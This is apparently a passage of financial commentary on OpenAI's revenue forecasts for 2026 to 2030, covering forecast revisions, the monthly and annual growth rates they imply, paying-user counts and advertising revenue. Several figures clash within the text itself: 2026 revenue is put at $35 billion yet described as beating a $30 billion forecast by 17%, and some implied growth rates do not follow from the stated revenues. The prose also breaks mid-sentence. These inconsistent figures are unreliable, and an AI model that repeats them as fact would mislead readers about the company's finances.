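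OpenAI's September 2026 revision spread the increase across years much more evenly than the February one. It raised the forecast for 2026 by 20%, for 2027–2029 combined by about 25%, and for 2030 by 24%. This pattern resembles the September 2025 revision, and is what one would expect if sales were running ahead of plan and OpenAI carried the improvement forward. Actual sales therefore explain the increase from $282 billion to $350 billion more easily than the increase from $200 billion to $282 billion. This doesn't make $350 billion more likely than $282 billion, because any extrapolation depends on the forecast it starts from.

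The 2027 forecast has changed the most and is now about 70% higher than it was in February. In 2025, Altman suggested revenue of $100 billion in 2027, which was far above the company's forecast at the time but is slightly below the current one.

To meet its new forecast of $105 billion in revenue for 2027, OpenAI would have to increase its sales by about 11% every month from the level of late November. It grew that fast throughout 2025, but it started that year with sales of about $500 million a month. It would start 2027 with more than $4 billion a month and end it with about $15 billion, or $175 billion annualized. The older forecast of $62 billion for 2027, which underlies the $280 billion forecast for 2030, requires growth of about 3% a month. OpenAI could therefore miss its new 2027 forecast by tens of billions of dollars and still beat the older one.

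### Why the 2027 and 2030 figures don't belong together

Together, the $105 billion figure for 2027 and the $350 billion figure for 2030 imply growth of 49% a year after 2027, compared with 66% in the February forecast. The two figures come from different documents written months apart, so the lower rate doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI now expects slower growth.

The July presentation probably had a lower figure for 2027. It showed $840 billion in revenue over five years, and subtracting $36 billion for 2026 and $350 billion for 2030 leaves $454 billion for the three years between. If revenue grew at a steady rate from 2027 to 2030, it would be about $90 billion in 2027. If growth slowed each year, as it usually does in a maturing company, the 2027 figure would be lower still. On either assumption, OpenAI has since raised its 2027 forecast by at least $15 billion.

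OpenAI may have raised its 2030 forecast as well without anyone reporting it, or it may have kept the $350 billion and moved some of the growth forward, perhaps because new data centers were due to open earlier. Any growth rate between the two years is a guess until one document with both forecasts becomes public.

### Growth still needed from 2026

Revenue of $35 billion in 2026 would be 167% higher than in 2025, compared with the 129% growth OpenAI had forecast. Revenue would then have to grow eightfold in four years, or 68% a year, to reach $280 billion in 2030. To reach $350 billion, it would have to grow tenfold, or 78% a year.

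The table compares these rates with the ones that OpenAI needed when it made each forecast, using the revenue it then expected for 2026.

| Forecast | 2030 revenue, $ billion | Growth per year needed from the 2026 revenue then expected | Growth per year needed from $35 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | about 200 | 61% | 55% |
| February 2026 | about 282 | 75% | 68% |
| September 2026 | 350 | 77% | 78% |

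OpenAI beat its 2026 forecast, so the annual growth it needed to reach $282 billion in 2030 fell by about seven percentage points. It then raised its 2030 forecast enough to cancel that reduction. The $282 billion is now easier to reach than it was in February, but anyone who thought 75% annual growth was unrealistic then has at least as much reason to doubt the current forecast.

OpenAI's sales at the end of November were well above the average for the year, so starting from them gives lower required growth rates. From $50 billion annualized, OpenAI would need to grow about 62% a year to take in $282 billion in 2030, or about 72% a year to take in $350 billion. Both rates rise with each month that sales stay flat.

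### What one year can test

OpenAI's September 2025 and February 2026 forecasts both put 2026 revenue at $30 billion, so that year's results can't be used to tell which forecast is more accurate. In February, OpenAI added $141 billion to its revenue forecast, but only $2 billion of that was for 2027, and the rest was for 2028 through 2030.

OpenAI is beating its 2026 forecast by 17%, which still gives the higher 2030 forecast some indirect support. Raising the September 2025 forecast for 2030 by the same percentage would bring it to about $233 billion, two-fifths of the way from $200 billion to $282 billion. This calculation assumes that the early lead will last for four years, which nobody can know from 2026 revenue alone.

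OpenAI's 2026 revenue beat its February forecast by 17%, which fits the suspicion that the company was deliberately cautious about the near term. But revenue was behind the steady path until June, and most of the improvement came in one quarter with several new models. The improvement may have been due to luck with those products, or the weak spring may have been bad luck.

Some assumptions behind the consumer forecast can already be compared with results. 金融界 reported that OpenAI told the Financial Times it had nearly 100 million paying users, and 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026) puts the number above 100 million. That is about 8% of OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users, close to the 8.5% it assumed for 2030. Consumer revenue was about $5 billion in the third quarter. Excluding roughly $250 million from advertising, that is about $16 a month per paying user, slightly less than the $17 the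 2030 forecast needs. The true average for consumers is probably a little higher, because the paying users may include employees with workplace accounts and because many people subscribed only toward the end of the quarter.

OpenAI may already have nearly the share of paying users and the average subscription price that it needs for 2030. It would then have to keep both steady while its audience more than doubles, which could be difficult if most new users live in poorer countries. But advertising revenue is far behind its 2026 forecast, and it makes up a much larger part of the 2030 forecast than consumer subscriptions do.

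Growth over a few months is a poor guide to the following years, because OpenAI's growth rate varied widely within eight months. If its second-quarter growth continued for a year, its revenue would rise by about 90%. At the third-quarter rate it would rise almost fivefold, and at the October and November rate it would not rise at all.

Revenue in 2027 will be a better test. If OpenAI takes in $105 billion that year, it will need growth of only 39% a year to reach $280 billion in 2030, and the growth rates in its September 2025 forecast would take it to $350 billion. If it takes in $62 billion, it will need growth of 66% a year to reach $280 billion and 78% to reach $350 billion. The September 2025 and February 2026 forecasts don't differ by much until 2028, and OpenAI won't have full-year revenue for 2028 until early 2029.
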